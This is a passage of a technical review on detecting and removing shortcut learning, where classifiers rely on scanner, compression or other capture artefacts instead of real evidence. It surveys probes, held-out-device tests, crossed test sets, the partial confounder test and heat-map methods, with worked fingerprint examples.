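cos = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It runs from −1 to 1. If the class weights are (2, 1) and the scanner weights are (1, −2), the top of the fraction is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two lists point in unrelated directions. Before the comparison, the researchers re-expressed the weights in terms of the main directions in which the features vary and dropped directions with almost no variation.

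The researchers tested the method on ultrasound images of fetuses, which the network had to classify as showing the head, abdomen, thigh bone or chest. A probe identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for predicting the class were nearly unrelated to the weights for predicting the scanner. The two sets of weights remained nearly unrelated when the network was also trained to recognise the scanner, which raised the AUC to 0.997.

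To check that the method could detect a shortcut, they built a training set in which one scanner supplied about 70% of the images of each body part. The similarity between class weights and scanner weights rose, most strongly in the network trained on both tasks. It stayed near zero when every scanner supplied 300 images of each body part. Accuracy was about the same in all cases, so it alone would not have revealed the change.

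The researchers also applied the method to SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth. Its weights were only weakly related to those for the scanner and moderately related to those for the length of the cervix, which doctors use to judge the risk. A similarity score is informative only if the probe can predict the property from the features. The researchers therefore dismissed the strong similarity with birth weight as meaningless, because the probe could barely predict birth weight.

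High similarity doesn't show whether the network uses the scanner to recognise the body part or the body part to recognise the scanner. The paper's claim that low similarity rules out a shortcut as the cause of poor results on a new scanner is also too strong. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 across the images, and the classifier uses only one while the probe uses only the other. The cosine similarity is 0, but the two outputs still rise and fall together.

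### Varying how much the network encodes

Another test is to change how strongly the network encodes a variable and see whether its behaviour changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) applied this mainly to a patient's age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Age is a harder case than a scanner because it can be a legitimate clue to disease, so they counted it as a shortcut only where relying on it made the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

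Their network detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and they added a second output that predicted age from the same features. During training, the researchers multiplied the age output's corrections to the shared layers by a chosen number. A positive number made the features carry more information about age, and a negative one made them carry less. They trained five networks for each of 25 numbers, 125 in total.

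For each network, Brown and colleagues measured the error, in years, of a probe's estimate of age, and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, these rates should change less with age as the probe's error grows, so the two measures should be negatively correlated.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation |
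|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Roughly none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The experiment also provides clear evidence that a network can encode age without relying on it much. Among networks from which a probe could estimate age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data, although both groups encoded age about equally well.

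A skin-disease model gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients. Changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on this unfairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The unfairness may have had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people, but the result was close to significant and doesn't rule out a small shortcut.

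Brown and colleagues did not test capture devices, but a developer could adapt their method by replacing age with the scanner, and unfairness with the gap in accuracy between prints that follow the pattern and prints that break it. The method assumes that the multiplier changes the encoding over a wide range and that the test set is large enough to measure differences between groups reliably. It shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how large its effect is. The bigger obstacle for a forensic laboratory is that the method requires training many versions of the model, which is impossible with a finished product from a vendor.

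### What the artefact can score alone

In the two-scanner example, a rule that uses only the scanner's name can score 80%. This is the artefact-only baseline, and it means the laboratory should not treat the model's 85% as proof that it reads ridges well. However, the baseline is a property of the data, so it cannot show whether the model uses the scanner. A model that ignored the scanner and got 85% right from the ridges alone would have the same baseline. The same-photograph classifier for kinship had this limitation too.

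Sahidullah and colleagues build such a baseline for sound recordings from one measurement, such as the share of a recording that contains no speech. They work out how common each value is among the genuine and the fake training recordings, then give each test recording the score

ℓ = log(how common its value is among genuine recordings / how common it is among fakes)

If a certain share of silence is four times as common among genuine recordings, ℓ is log 4, or about 1.4. A dataset designer wants ℓ close to 0 for every recording, because the measurement then gives almost no clue to the label.

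If the suspected artefact is hard to isolate, the laboratory can hide the evidence instead. It might blank out the fingerprint ridges, train a new model on what remains, such as the border and background, and test whether that model beats chance. The blank area must have the same shape in every image, or its outline may become a cue, as it did with the masked irises. Testing the original model on blanked images is less useful. A good score would show that it can use the background, but a poor score might only mean that it wasn't trained on prints without ridges.

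A baseline near chance shows that the artefact can't explain the score by itself, at least in the form given to the baseline. The artefact could still matter in combination with something else. For example, the scanner might not predict the label across the whole dataset but might predict it among prints from one office.

### A scanner absent from training

Pritha and colleagues found an error in their own software with a held-out-device test. They had 460 liver examinations from three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage of scarring, was present in 38%, 61% and 52% of the examinations from each scanner, respectively. One of their models, a random forest, used 198 measurements, mostly of texture and shape. When they trained it on data from all three scanners, as is usual, its AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726. When they trained it on only the other two, the AUC was 0.171.

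A score so far below 0.5 suggested that a cue had reversed. The researchers found that their software had cropped the wrong region in 115 examinations and set nearly all the measurements to zero. On the first two scanners, 80% of the affected patients had cirrhosis, compared with 43% of the others, so the forest could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. But none of the 22 affected patients on the third scanner had it. After the researchers fixed the error, the AUC was 0.568 with all scanners in training and 0.519 with the third held out.

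They then corrupted the measurements in 24 ways. They scored the forest by its C index, the chance that, of two patients from the same scanner, it gives the higher score to the one with more advanced scarring. The corruptions never changed the C index by more than 0.013 in the usual arrangement, but they lowered it by as much as 0.090 on held-out scanners.

A neural network significantly outperformed the forest only on scanners held out of training, where their C indexes were 0.646 and 0.561. With every scanner in training, they scored 0.750 and 0.723, and the difference was not significant.

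The result can be misleading. A moderate drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar images instead of a shortcut, and a shortcut can go undetected if it also works at the new site. The mix of classes can also hide poor accuracy on one class. Suppose the laboratory tests its fingerprint model on prints from a third scanner whose images resemble those from scanner 1, and the model gets 95% of A prints and 45% of B prints right. If 90% of the new prints belong to class A, the model's overall accuracy is 90%, higher than before.

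Small groups can also make results unreliable. Only five patients on the third liver scanner had little or no scarring, so one patient could change the AUC for detecting scarring by up to 0.2. A model that combined the forest and the network beat the network by exactly 0.2 on this comparison. The combined model was ahead on average across all scanners and tasks, but fell behind when the researchers left this comparison out.

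A threshold that doesn't suit the new device can also be mistaken for a shortcut. On the second liver scanner, the network ranked patients fairly well, but at the standard threshold its accuracy for cirrhosis was 39%, the same as always answering "no cirrhosis". A threshold chosen for that scanner raised accuracy to 74%. The test device also has to be new to the developers as well as to the model. Pritha and colleagues acknowledge that they had used the third scanner to check earlier versions of their models, so it was not a fully independent test.

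### Scoring each cell

In a crossed test set, every label occurs with every device, and the laboratory reports accuracy for each combination. The two-scanner collection already contains all four. Suppose the model that scored 85% overall produced these results:

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 95% of 400 prints right | 45% of 100 prints right |
| Class B | 45% of 100 prints right | 95% of 400 prints right |

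The model gets 95% right on the 800 prints where scanner and label agree and 45% on the 200 where they conflict. On a balanced set, its accuracy would be the average of the two, 70%. If the link between scanner and label reversed (φ = −0.6), its accuracy would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%.

The table also shows how much the model relies on each cue. On scanner 1, it answers "A" for 95% of A prints and 55% of B prints. On scanner 2, the figures are 45% and 5%. The share of "A" answers differs by 40 percentage points between classes and by 50 between scanners. The model does use some information from the ridges, but the scanner affects its answers more.

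Accuracy on scanner 2 falls for A prints and rises for B prints. If the scanner simply produced poor images, accuracy would usually fall for both classes.

The pattern shows that the model's answers depend on the scanner, but it doesn't prove that the model learned this from a link between scanner and class in its training data. Blur from scanner 2 might make any ridge pattern look more like class B, even to a model trained on perfectly balanced prints. To find out where the dependence came from, a developer would have to retrain the model with a different link, as Bender and colleagues did with their photoacoustic devices.

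Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) make a similar comparison using AUC in *DDxBasis*. One suspected cue in their chest X-rays was the view, meaning whether the beam passed through the patient from the front or from the back. For each disease, they compared sick patients from the view where the disease was common with healthy patients from the view where it was rare, then reversed the views. The AUC was 0.881 when the view helped and 0.656 when it misled. Part of the gap might reflect real differences between patients, because people too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken from the front.

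The same audit found that the skin-disease model depended little on a cue that a probe would have flagged. One group of the model's features separated lesions that surgeons had removed from lesions that doctors had only monitored, with an AUC of 0.86. But the difference between comparisons where this cue was helpful and those where it was misleading was only 0.02.

A crossed test needs enough prints in the conflicting cells. With 100 prints, an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test also can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of the people scanned on it. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found that scanner identity influenced its predictions more than any other background variable it included, but notes that this could reflect differences between the people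 scanned at each site. If the office with scanner 2 fingerprints more manual workers, worn ridges could produce some of the pattern in the table.

### The partial confounder test

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents a significance test for whether a model's predictions depend on a suspected confounder, such as how the image was made. The test needs only the true labels, the model's predictions and a record of the confounder, so it can be run on a trained model without retraining it.

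The partial confounder test checks whether predictions are related to the scanner among prints with the same true label. Its null hypothesis is that they are unrelated. A simple correlation between predictions and scanner would not be enough. Even a perfect model would predict "A" more often for scanner 1, because most A prints come from that scanner.

The test shuffles the record of the confounder many times while preserving its link with the label. With two classes and two scanners, a laboratory could shuffle the scanner names among the A prints, and separately among the B prints, then compare the real link between predictions and scanner with the links in the shuffled versions. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the link is at least as strong as the real one. Among the A prints in the example, the real difference in accuracy between scanners is 50 points, while shuffling would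 typically produce a difference of about 4.

For continuous variables, Spisak fits a curve for how the confounder depends on the label. The test assumes that this curve and the spread around it are roughly right, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the predictions. In simulations, false alarms stayed at the expected rate except when the data were extremely far from a normal distribution. With 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 50 cases, it had at least a 50% chance of detecting one that explained about 12%.

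He applied it to a model that predicted autism from the brain activity of 866 people. The predictions shared 12.6% of their variation with the diagnosis and 16.9% with the imaging centre, and the test detected bias from the centre (p < 0.0001). It still detected bias after correction with ComBat (p = 0.009), but not after a simpler correction that subtracted each centre's estimated effect from the measurements.

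The full confounder test, a companion to the partial test, has the null hypothesis that the confounder explains the model's entire success. A small p-value indicates bias in the partial test, but in the full test it means the confounder can't be the whole explanation. Researchers now use the two together, as in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of brain scans from the UK Biobank.

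A significant partial test doesn't always mean the model is using a shortcut. If the label is coarse, such as "diseased" or "healthy", and one hospital treats more severe cases, a model that reads only the disease will give that hospital's patients higher scores. A non-significant result in a small sample is weak evidence that there is no shortcut. The p-value also doesn't measure how much harm the bias does.

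### Changing the capture and keeping the subject

The strongest test changes only the suspected cause. An operator captures the same finger on both scanners, so the ridges, the person and the right label stay the same, and the laboratory compares the model's answers. If the model in the example behaves as its table suggests, it will answer "A" for about 95 of 100 class A fingers on scanner 1 and for about 45 of the same fingers on scanner 2. At least 50 answers must then have changed because of something in the capture.

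Two captures of the same finger differ in pressure, moisture and position, even on the same scanner. The operator should therefore capture each finger at least twice on each scanner, in varying order, to measure how much the model's output varies on the same scanner.

Tests of compression avoid this problem because the laboratory can alter the same file. But compression can also destroy evidence, so the laboratory should check, as Ricker and colleagues did, whether the scores of both classes move in the same direction. The results apply only to the changes tested, so a model unaffected by recompression may still depend on which scanner was used.

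Sahidullah and colleagues trained two spoof detectors, the Gaussian mixture model described earlier and a neural network called AASIST, on unaltered speech recordings, then tested them on recordings altered in this way. Compressing only the genuine test recordings as MP3 files gave the mixture model an equal error rate of 61%, while compressing only the fakes gave 4%. Compression therefore made the mixture model more likely to score recordings as fake, even though its training data had no deliberate link between compression and label. AASIST was much less sensitive to MP3 compression, with error rates of 4.0% and 1.6%, but adding noise to the genuine recordings raised its error rate to 13.3%.

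Altering one class of training recordings tests whether a detector would learn an artefact if the data contained it. The detector AASIST learned to use noise. When noise marked one class in training and the other class in testing, its error rate was above 99.8%. The noise being unfamiliar explains little of this, because adding noise to every test recording after ordinary training gave an error rate of only 14.7%. When MP3 compression marked opposite classes in training and testing, the error rate was 36%. In the same test with pauses replaced by digital silence, it was 1.9% when the researchers had altered the genuine recordings in training and 27.1% when they had altered the fakes.

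### From error rates to a regression

An error rate doesn't show whether genuine recordings scored lower or fakes scored higher. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore model the score itself with a linear mixed-effects regression, which combines effects that apply to every recording with shifts shared by a group, such as all recordings of one speaker:

s = μ + d × y + β × u + b + ε

The table explains each term and applies it to the two-scanner example, where s is 1 if the model answers "A" and 0 if it answers "B".

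| Term | Meaning | In the two-scanner example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The model's score for one item | 1 for "A", 0 for "B" |
| μ | Average score of the negative class when u is 0 | 0.05 |
| y | True label, 1 or 0 | 1 for class A |
| d | How much the true class changes the score | 0.40 |
| u | The suspected nuisance variable | 1 for scanner 1 |
| β | How much the nuisance variable changes the score | 0.50 |
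| b | A random shift shared by a group | All prints from one person |
| ε | Whatever remains unexplained | Other differences between prints |

For an A print from scanner 1, the expected score is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.95, which matches the 95% in the cell table. If a model's scores did not depend on the scanner, β would be 0.

For the altered speech recordings, the researchers replaced u with two variables. One measures how differently a test recording was treated from the genuine training recordings, and the other measures how differently it was treated from the fake ones. They gave the variables equal and opposite coefficients, so the expected gap between genuine and fake scores is d + 2β if the link between alteration and label stays the same, and d − 2β if it reverses. They standardised the scores in each condition, so the coefficients are in standard deviations.

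| Alteration | Mixture model, d | Mixture model, β | AASIST, d | AASIST, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Added noise | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Changed loudness | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Pauses replaced by digital silence | 0.24 | 0.34 | 2.14 | 0.09 |
| Coarser rounding (µ-law) | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.24 |

With noise, the mixture model scores genuine recordings higher than fakes by 0.12 + 1.06 = 1.18 when the link is kept. When the link is reversed, the gap becomes 0.12 − 1.06 = −0.94, so fakes score higher than genuine recordings. Loudness has almost no effect on either detector.

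The regression is only a rough summary. For µ-law and the mixture model, it predicts that genuine recordings will still score slightly higher after the reversal (0.55 − 0.34 = 0.21), but the measured error rate was about 80%, so fakes usually scored higher. The researchers accept a linear model because people can understand it, and they report how well it fits.

They also applied it to the original, unaltered recordings. Here the nuisance variable was the baseline score ℓ, calculated from either the noise level or the share of the recording without speech. They gave genuine and fake recordings separate coefficients and allowed random shifts for each speaker and each type of attack. The share without speech mattered much more than the noise level. For genuine recordings, a one-point rise in ℓ went with a rise of 3.8 points in the mixture model's score and 3.9 in AASIST's.

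That fits a detector that treats silence as a sign of real speech. But for fakes the coefficients were −2.7 and −1.5, so fakes whose amount of silence was more typical of real speech received lower scores, the opposite of what such a detector should do. The paper doesn't explain this. Without an intervention that changes the silence, its amount may be a proxy for some other property of the fakes. The regression explained 78–85% of the variation in scores, but this includes the effects of the true label, the speaker and the type of attack, so it is weak evidence about silence itself.

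### Same voice or same recording?

The second application is speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings contain the same person's voice. Sahidullah and colleagues tested an existing network, ECAPA, on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube. They used about 290,000 same-speaker pairs of recordings and as many different-speaker pairs. In some same-speaker pairs, both recordings came from the same YouTube video, so they shared a microphone, a room and background noise.

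| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording | Different gender and country | 0.11% |
| Same recording | Same gender and country | 0.39% |
| Different recordings | Different gender and country | 0.69% |
| Different recordings | Same gender and country | 2.63% |

The same network's error rate varies by a factor of 24 across the rows, depending on the choice of pairs. The researchers recommend taking same-speaker pairs from different recording conditions and different-speaker pairs from conditions as similar as possible, so that a program gains nothing by merely recognising the room. A test that resembles customers' normal use, in which people often have the same phone each time, measures voice and phone together, though a company might reasonably want such a test.

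In the regression, sharing a speaker added 0.534 to the similarity score, and sharing a recording added 0.171, about a third as much. Sharing a gender added only 0.009 and sharing a country 0.011, but matching both raised the error rate from 0.69% to 2.63%. The averages can hide this effect because errors come from the most confusable pairs.

The value for recordings reflects more than the microphone and room, because a speaker's mood, health and way of speaking also stay much the same within one video. Only same-speaker pairs shared a recording, so the data can't show whether two different people recorded together would also seem more alike. The evidence on the network that matched different fingers has the same gap, because no inked card held prints from two people.

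### Artefacts nobody recorded or suspected

Most of these tests require someone to name the artefact and know which images have it. Without a record of the scanner, a laboratory can't train a probe, fill in the four cells or run the partial confounder test. Sahidullah and colleagues list this need for records among the limits of their method. They also note that choosing the alterations took knowledge of speech, and that they tested each alteration separately, whereas real recordings differ in many ways at once.

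*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 ways of detecting shortcuts, but the user still has to supply the suspected attribute. When 12 of these methods were tested on artificial features, three always reported a shortcut when there was none. Four never reported even a strong one, because they rely on training or prediction data that the artificial features lacked. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms.

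A laboratory can check whether a test is sensitive enough by adding an artefact to the images and seeing whether the test detects it. Huang and colleagues drew a small green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in their skin images. Moving the dot to the other lesions in the test set lowered accuracy by 25 points. If a test misses an added dot, its negative results are weak evidence that the model ignores other artefacts, and even a test that detects the dot may miss a fainter trace.

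The held-out-device test is a partial exception, because it can reveal a problem nobody anticipated. It exposed the empty liver crops only because they were associated with cirrhosis on two scanners but not on the third. If the association had existed on all three, the model would have passed. Likewise, if every laboratory cleans the scanner plate before recording fake fingers but not before recording real ones, a clean plate will predict "fake" at every site, and no comparison between sites will reveal the problem.

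If operators capture items of both classes in random order on the same devices, the day, the operator and the state of the scanner can correlate with the label only by chance. This protects even against differences nobody has thought of, which later testing cannot do. It does not remove differences that come with the class itself, such as the metal retractors that held dead people's eyelids open. It also cannot fix a collection that has already been captured, but a laboratory can use this method to build a small new test set.

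## Can heat maps show what a model relies on?

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it affected a model's answer. Unlike most of the tests in the previous section, it doesn't require anyone to name the suspected artefact in advance. Heat maps can expose a visible cue in one part of the image, such as a caption or a metal instrument, but they are poor at exposing traces that cover the whole image, as most scanner and compression traces do.

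### How programs compute heat maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps from the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. If making a pixel one unit brighter would lower the score for "horse" by 0.02, the map's value there is 0.02, because the map shows only the size of the change, not its direction. The map marks the pixels the score is most sensitive to, but those aren't necessarily the pixels that produced the score.

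Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the network's internal features instead of its pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps. These are small grids in which each cell records how strongly one learned pattern appears in that part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would change if each cell's value rose slightly, then averages the results over each feature map to get its weight, α. The heat at each position is

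heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps' values there. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and values of 3 and 1 in the central cell. The heat there is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Negative totals become 0 because the map is meant to show only evidence for the class. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The resulting map is coarse. If the grid is 14 by 14 and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, enough for several ridges of a shrunken fingerprint. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can show where a cat is without making clear why the network classified it as a tiger cat.

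### Pictures made to excite a network

Feature visualisation creates a new picture instead of explaining the answer for an existing one. Simonyan and colleagues started with a blank image and calculated how to change each pixel to raise the score for a chosen class. They adjusted the pixels slightly and repeated the process, leaving the network's weights unchanged. This is gradient ascent, and it looks for the image I that maximises

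S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. Replacing S with the activity of one internal unit produces a picture of what excites that unit.

Such a picture could reveal that a network responds to scanner noise. But *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that, without further constraints, the procedure tends to fill the image with noise and meaningless fine patterns, whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore blur the image at each step, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or shift the image at random. These remedies suppress the kind of fine detail that makes up sensor noise.

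If a synthetic picture captures what a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same internal units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this layer by layer in *Don't trust your eyes*, taking the similarity between photographs of the same class as the best result they could expect. In ordinary networks, the synthetic pictures activated largely different units. Ridge-like shapes in such a picture are therefore weak evidence that a network uses ridges when it processes real prints.

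### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known success of heat maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and works backward through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

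The researchers compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heat maps often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there that named their source and that nobody had noticed.

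The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which considerably weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them. The program shrinks all the maps to the same size, clusters similar ones and picks out well-separated groups for a person to examine. For the older classifier, it found four groups of horse pictures, in which the heat fell on:

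- the horse and rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The same analysis revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

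Both shortcuts were in a different part of the image from the object. The method groups maps by where the heat falls, so it would probably miss a cue in the same place as the real evidence. The maps also only suggested what the classifiers were using, and confirming it required editing the pictures.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

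A network counted as relying on the mark if adding the mark to pictures it had assigned to other classes made it switch more than 85% of them to the marked class. For a network to count as normal, that figure had to be below 10% for every mark and class.

The researchers tested four kinds of pixel-level heat map, but not Grad-CAM. They scored each map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the mark. Scores of 0.2–0.4 are weak, and scores above 0.75 are high. The table gives the range across the four methods.

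| Task | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag | Network relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. For dog breeds, the ranges for these two cases overlap almost completely, so a highlighted tag was little evidence of a shortcut. The maps mostly failed to reveal the blur, but the size of this failure is uncertain because an appendix gives much higher figures for blur in the bone-age task (0.49–0.92) on what appears to be the same measure.

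The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies example images, such as pictures with hospital tags. It detected reliance on the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for those marks, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it performed poorly on blur. Tests of other concepts revealed none of the marks. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected an answer.

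Researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
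|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heat maps made people slightly more cautious about the faulty classifier, but their median response of 3 was not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some kinds of explanation may be effective at detecting an unknown shortcut, and proposes a way to compare how well they do so.

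### Noise among the ridges

Sensor noise and compression are harder to expose than a tag because they occupy the same pixels as the evidence. A heat map shows where the network detected a useful feature, but not what that feature was. In the Grad-CAM example, the heat in the central cell would still be 1.3 if the feature map with the value of 3 responded to scanner noise instead of forks in the ridges.

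Compression may leave its clearest traces along the ridges of a print, because a blank background contains little detail for it to damage. A network that reads compression could therefore produce heat along the ridges rather than all over the image. The heat maps of Guo and colleagues highlighted ridges near the centre of the print, so they can't show whether the network relied on ridge direction or on the effects of moisture, ink or compression.

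A finer map may not solve this. SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, then averages their maps. Adebayo and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the brightness range, which would hide the roughly 1% variation typical of a sensor's own pattern.

Heat on the background is more informative, because the background has no ridges. Similarly, heat maps of dead people's eyes highlighted metal retractors, which the researchers could then crop out. After cropping, a map centred on the iris could not show whether the network was using decay or poor focus, since both affect the same area.

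### Comparing maps across three models

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) compares the heat maps of different networks to look for shortcuts that people can't see. The researchers studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and trained some on data in which the disease was linked to sex or race. They found it hard to tell by eye whether those networks used the same brain regions as networks trained to recognise sex or race.

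They therefore ranked the brain regions by average heat for three networks: one trained on the linked data, a baseline trained on less biased data, and one trained to recognise sex or race. They subtracted the baseline's ranks from those of the other two networks and correlated the two sets of differences. The table gives the correlations for two types of network.

| Link in the training data | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
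|---|---|---|
| Sex, first dataset | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second dataset | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Subtracting the same baseline from both sets of ranks inflates these correlations. Even if the two sets were unrelated, their differences from the baseline would correlate, at about 0.5 if the baseline and both sets varied equally. The researchers ran a further test to account for this, and only the first sex dataset gave a significant result for both types of network.

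Their later method, OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, handles the baseline better. It compares the network under test (T) with one trained to recognise the suspected attribute (A) and a baseline trained on balanced data (B). The researchers divided each image into regions, ranked the regions by average heat and took each region's median rank across all test images. They then calculated the partial correlation, which measures how far T and A agree beyond what B can explain:

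partial correlation = (r(T,A) − r(T,B) × r(A,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(A,B)²))

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two networks' ranks. If r is 0.8 between T and A, and 0.5 between each of them and B, the result is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.73.

The researchers tested OSCAR on three tasks whose labels were linked to sex in the training data. The partial correlation was 0.85–0.97 for recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, 0.76–0.92 for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

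In the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the link between sex and label, so φ between them had a magnitude of 0.99. T and A therefore had almost the same training task, so their maps' agreement is unsurprising. Better evidence came when the researchers weakened the link, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. A probe was much less informative. For ResNet50 on faces, it identified gender almost equally well from the features of the most biased network (AUC 0.982) and the baseline (AUC 0.972).

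OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. For faces, the main contributions came from areas such as the lower face, while for X-rays they were spread widely. To test whether these regions mattered, the researchers reduced their influence on the network's final answer and increased that of regions linked to the task. These adjustments worked much better on faces, where the cue was localised, than on X-rays. For ResNet50 on faces, the lowest accuracy for any group of people rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when the adjustments were moved to random places. On X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for another network, InceptionV3.

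OSCAR has several limits for a forensic laboratory. Someone must name and record the suspected attribute and train two additional networks, both on balanced data. The images must line up so that each region shows the same thing in every image, which is difficult with partial crime-scene marks. OSCAR gives a result for a whole dataset, not for one disputed image. Achara and colleagues tested it only with sex as the attribute, not capture device. A device trace spread evenly across the image might leave no consistent ranking of regions to compare.

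A laboratory with scanner records and enough prints for a balanced set can already measure the scanner's effect on the model's answers directly, by scoring each combination of scanner and label. OSCAR adds a possible location for the cue.

### How far a clean map should reassure

The value of a clean heat map depends on the suspected shortcut. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its fingerprint model reads a label on the card's border instead of the ridges. If 90% of models that read ridges produce maps centred on the ridges, and 10% of models that read the border do too, a ridge-centred map lowers the laboratory's suspicion to 10%.

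If the suspected cue is scanner noise, perhaps 80% of models that rely on it would also produce ridge-centred maps. The same map would then lower the probability that the model relies on scanner noise only from 50% to 47%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for fingerprint models.

Even for a visible cue, the choice of images affects what a heat map can reveal. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class that the cue favours. If a print has no border label, its map can't show how the model treats prints that have one.

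A laboratory can check whether its heat maps would reveal reliance on scanner noise by training a second model on a set of prints designed so that the noise predicts the label. If that model's maps also centre on the ridges, the original model's maps are not evidence that it ignores the noise.

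## Can the dependence be removed?

The most reliable way to stop a classifier from relying on the capture device is to collect data in which the device doesn't predict the label. Changing the images, the training or the trained network later can weaken the dependence, but it can't provide comparisons that are missing from the collected data.

### Preventing the link during collection

Capturing every class on every scanner in random order protects a training set just as it protects a test set. A laboratory training a fake-finger detector should randomise fingers individually rather than in batches. Even random assignment leaves some correlation between the label and the scanner, day or operator, typically about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of units assigned. This is about 0.03 for 1,000 fingers assigned individually, but about 0.23 for 20 batches that are each all real or all fake. The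 higher figure is close to the level at which Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic classifiers became visibly biased.

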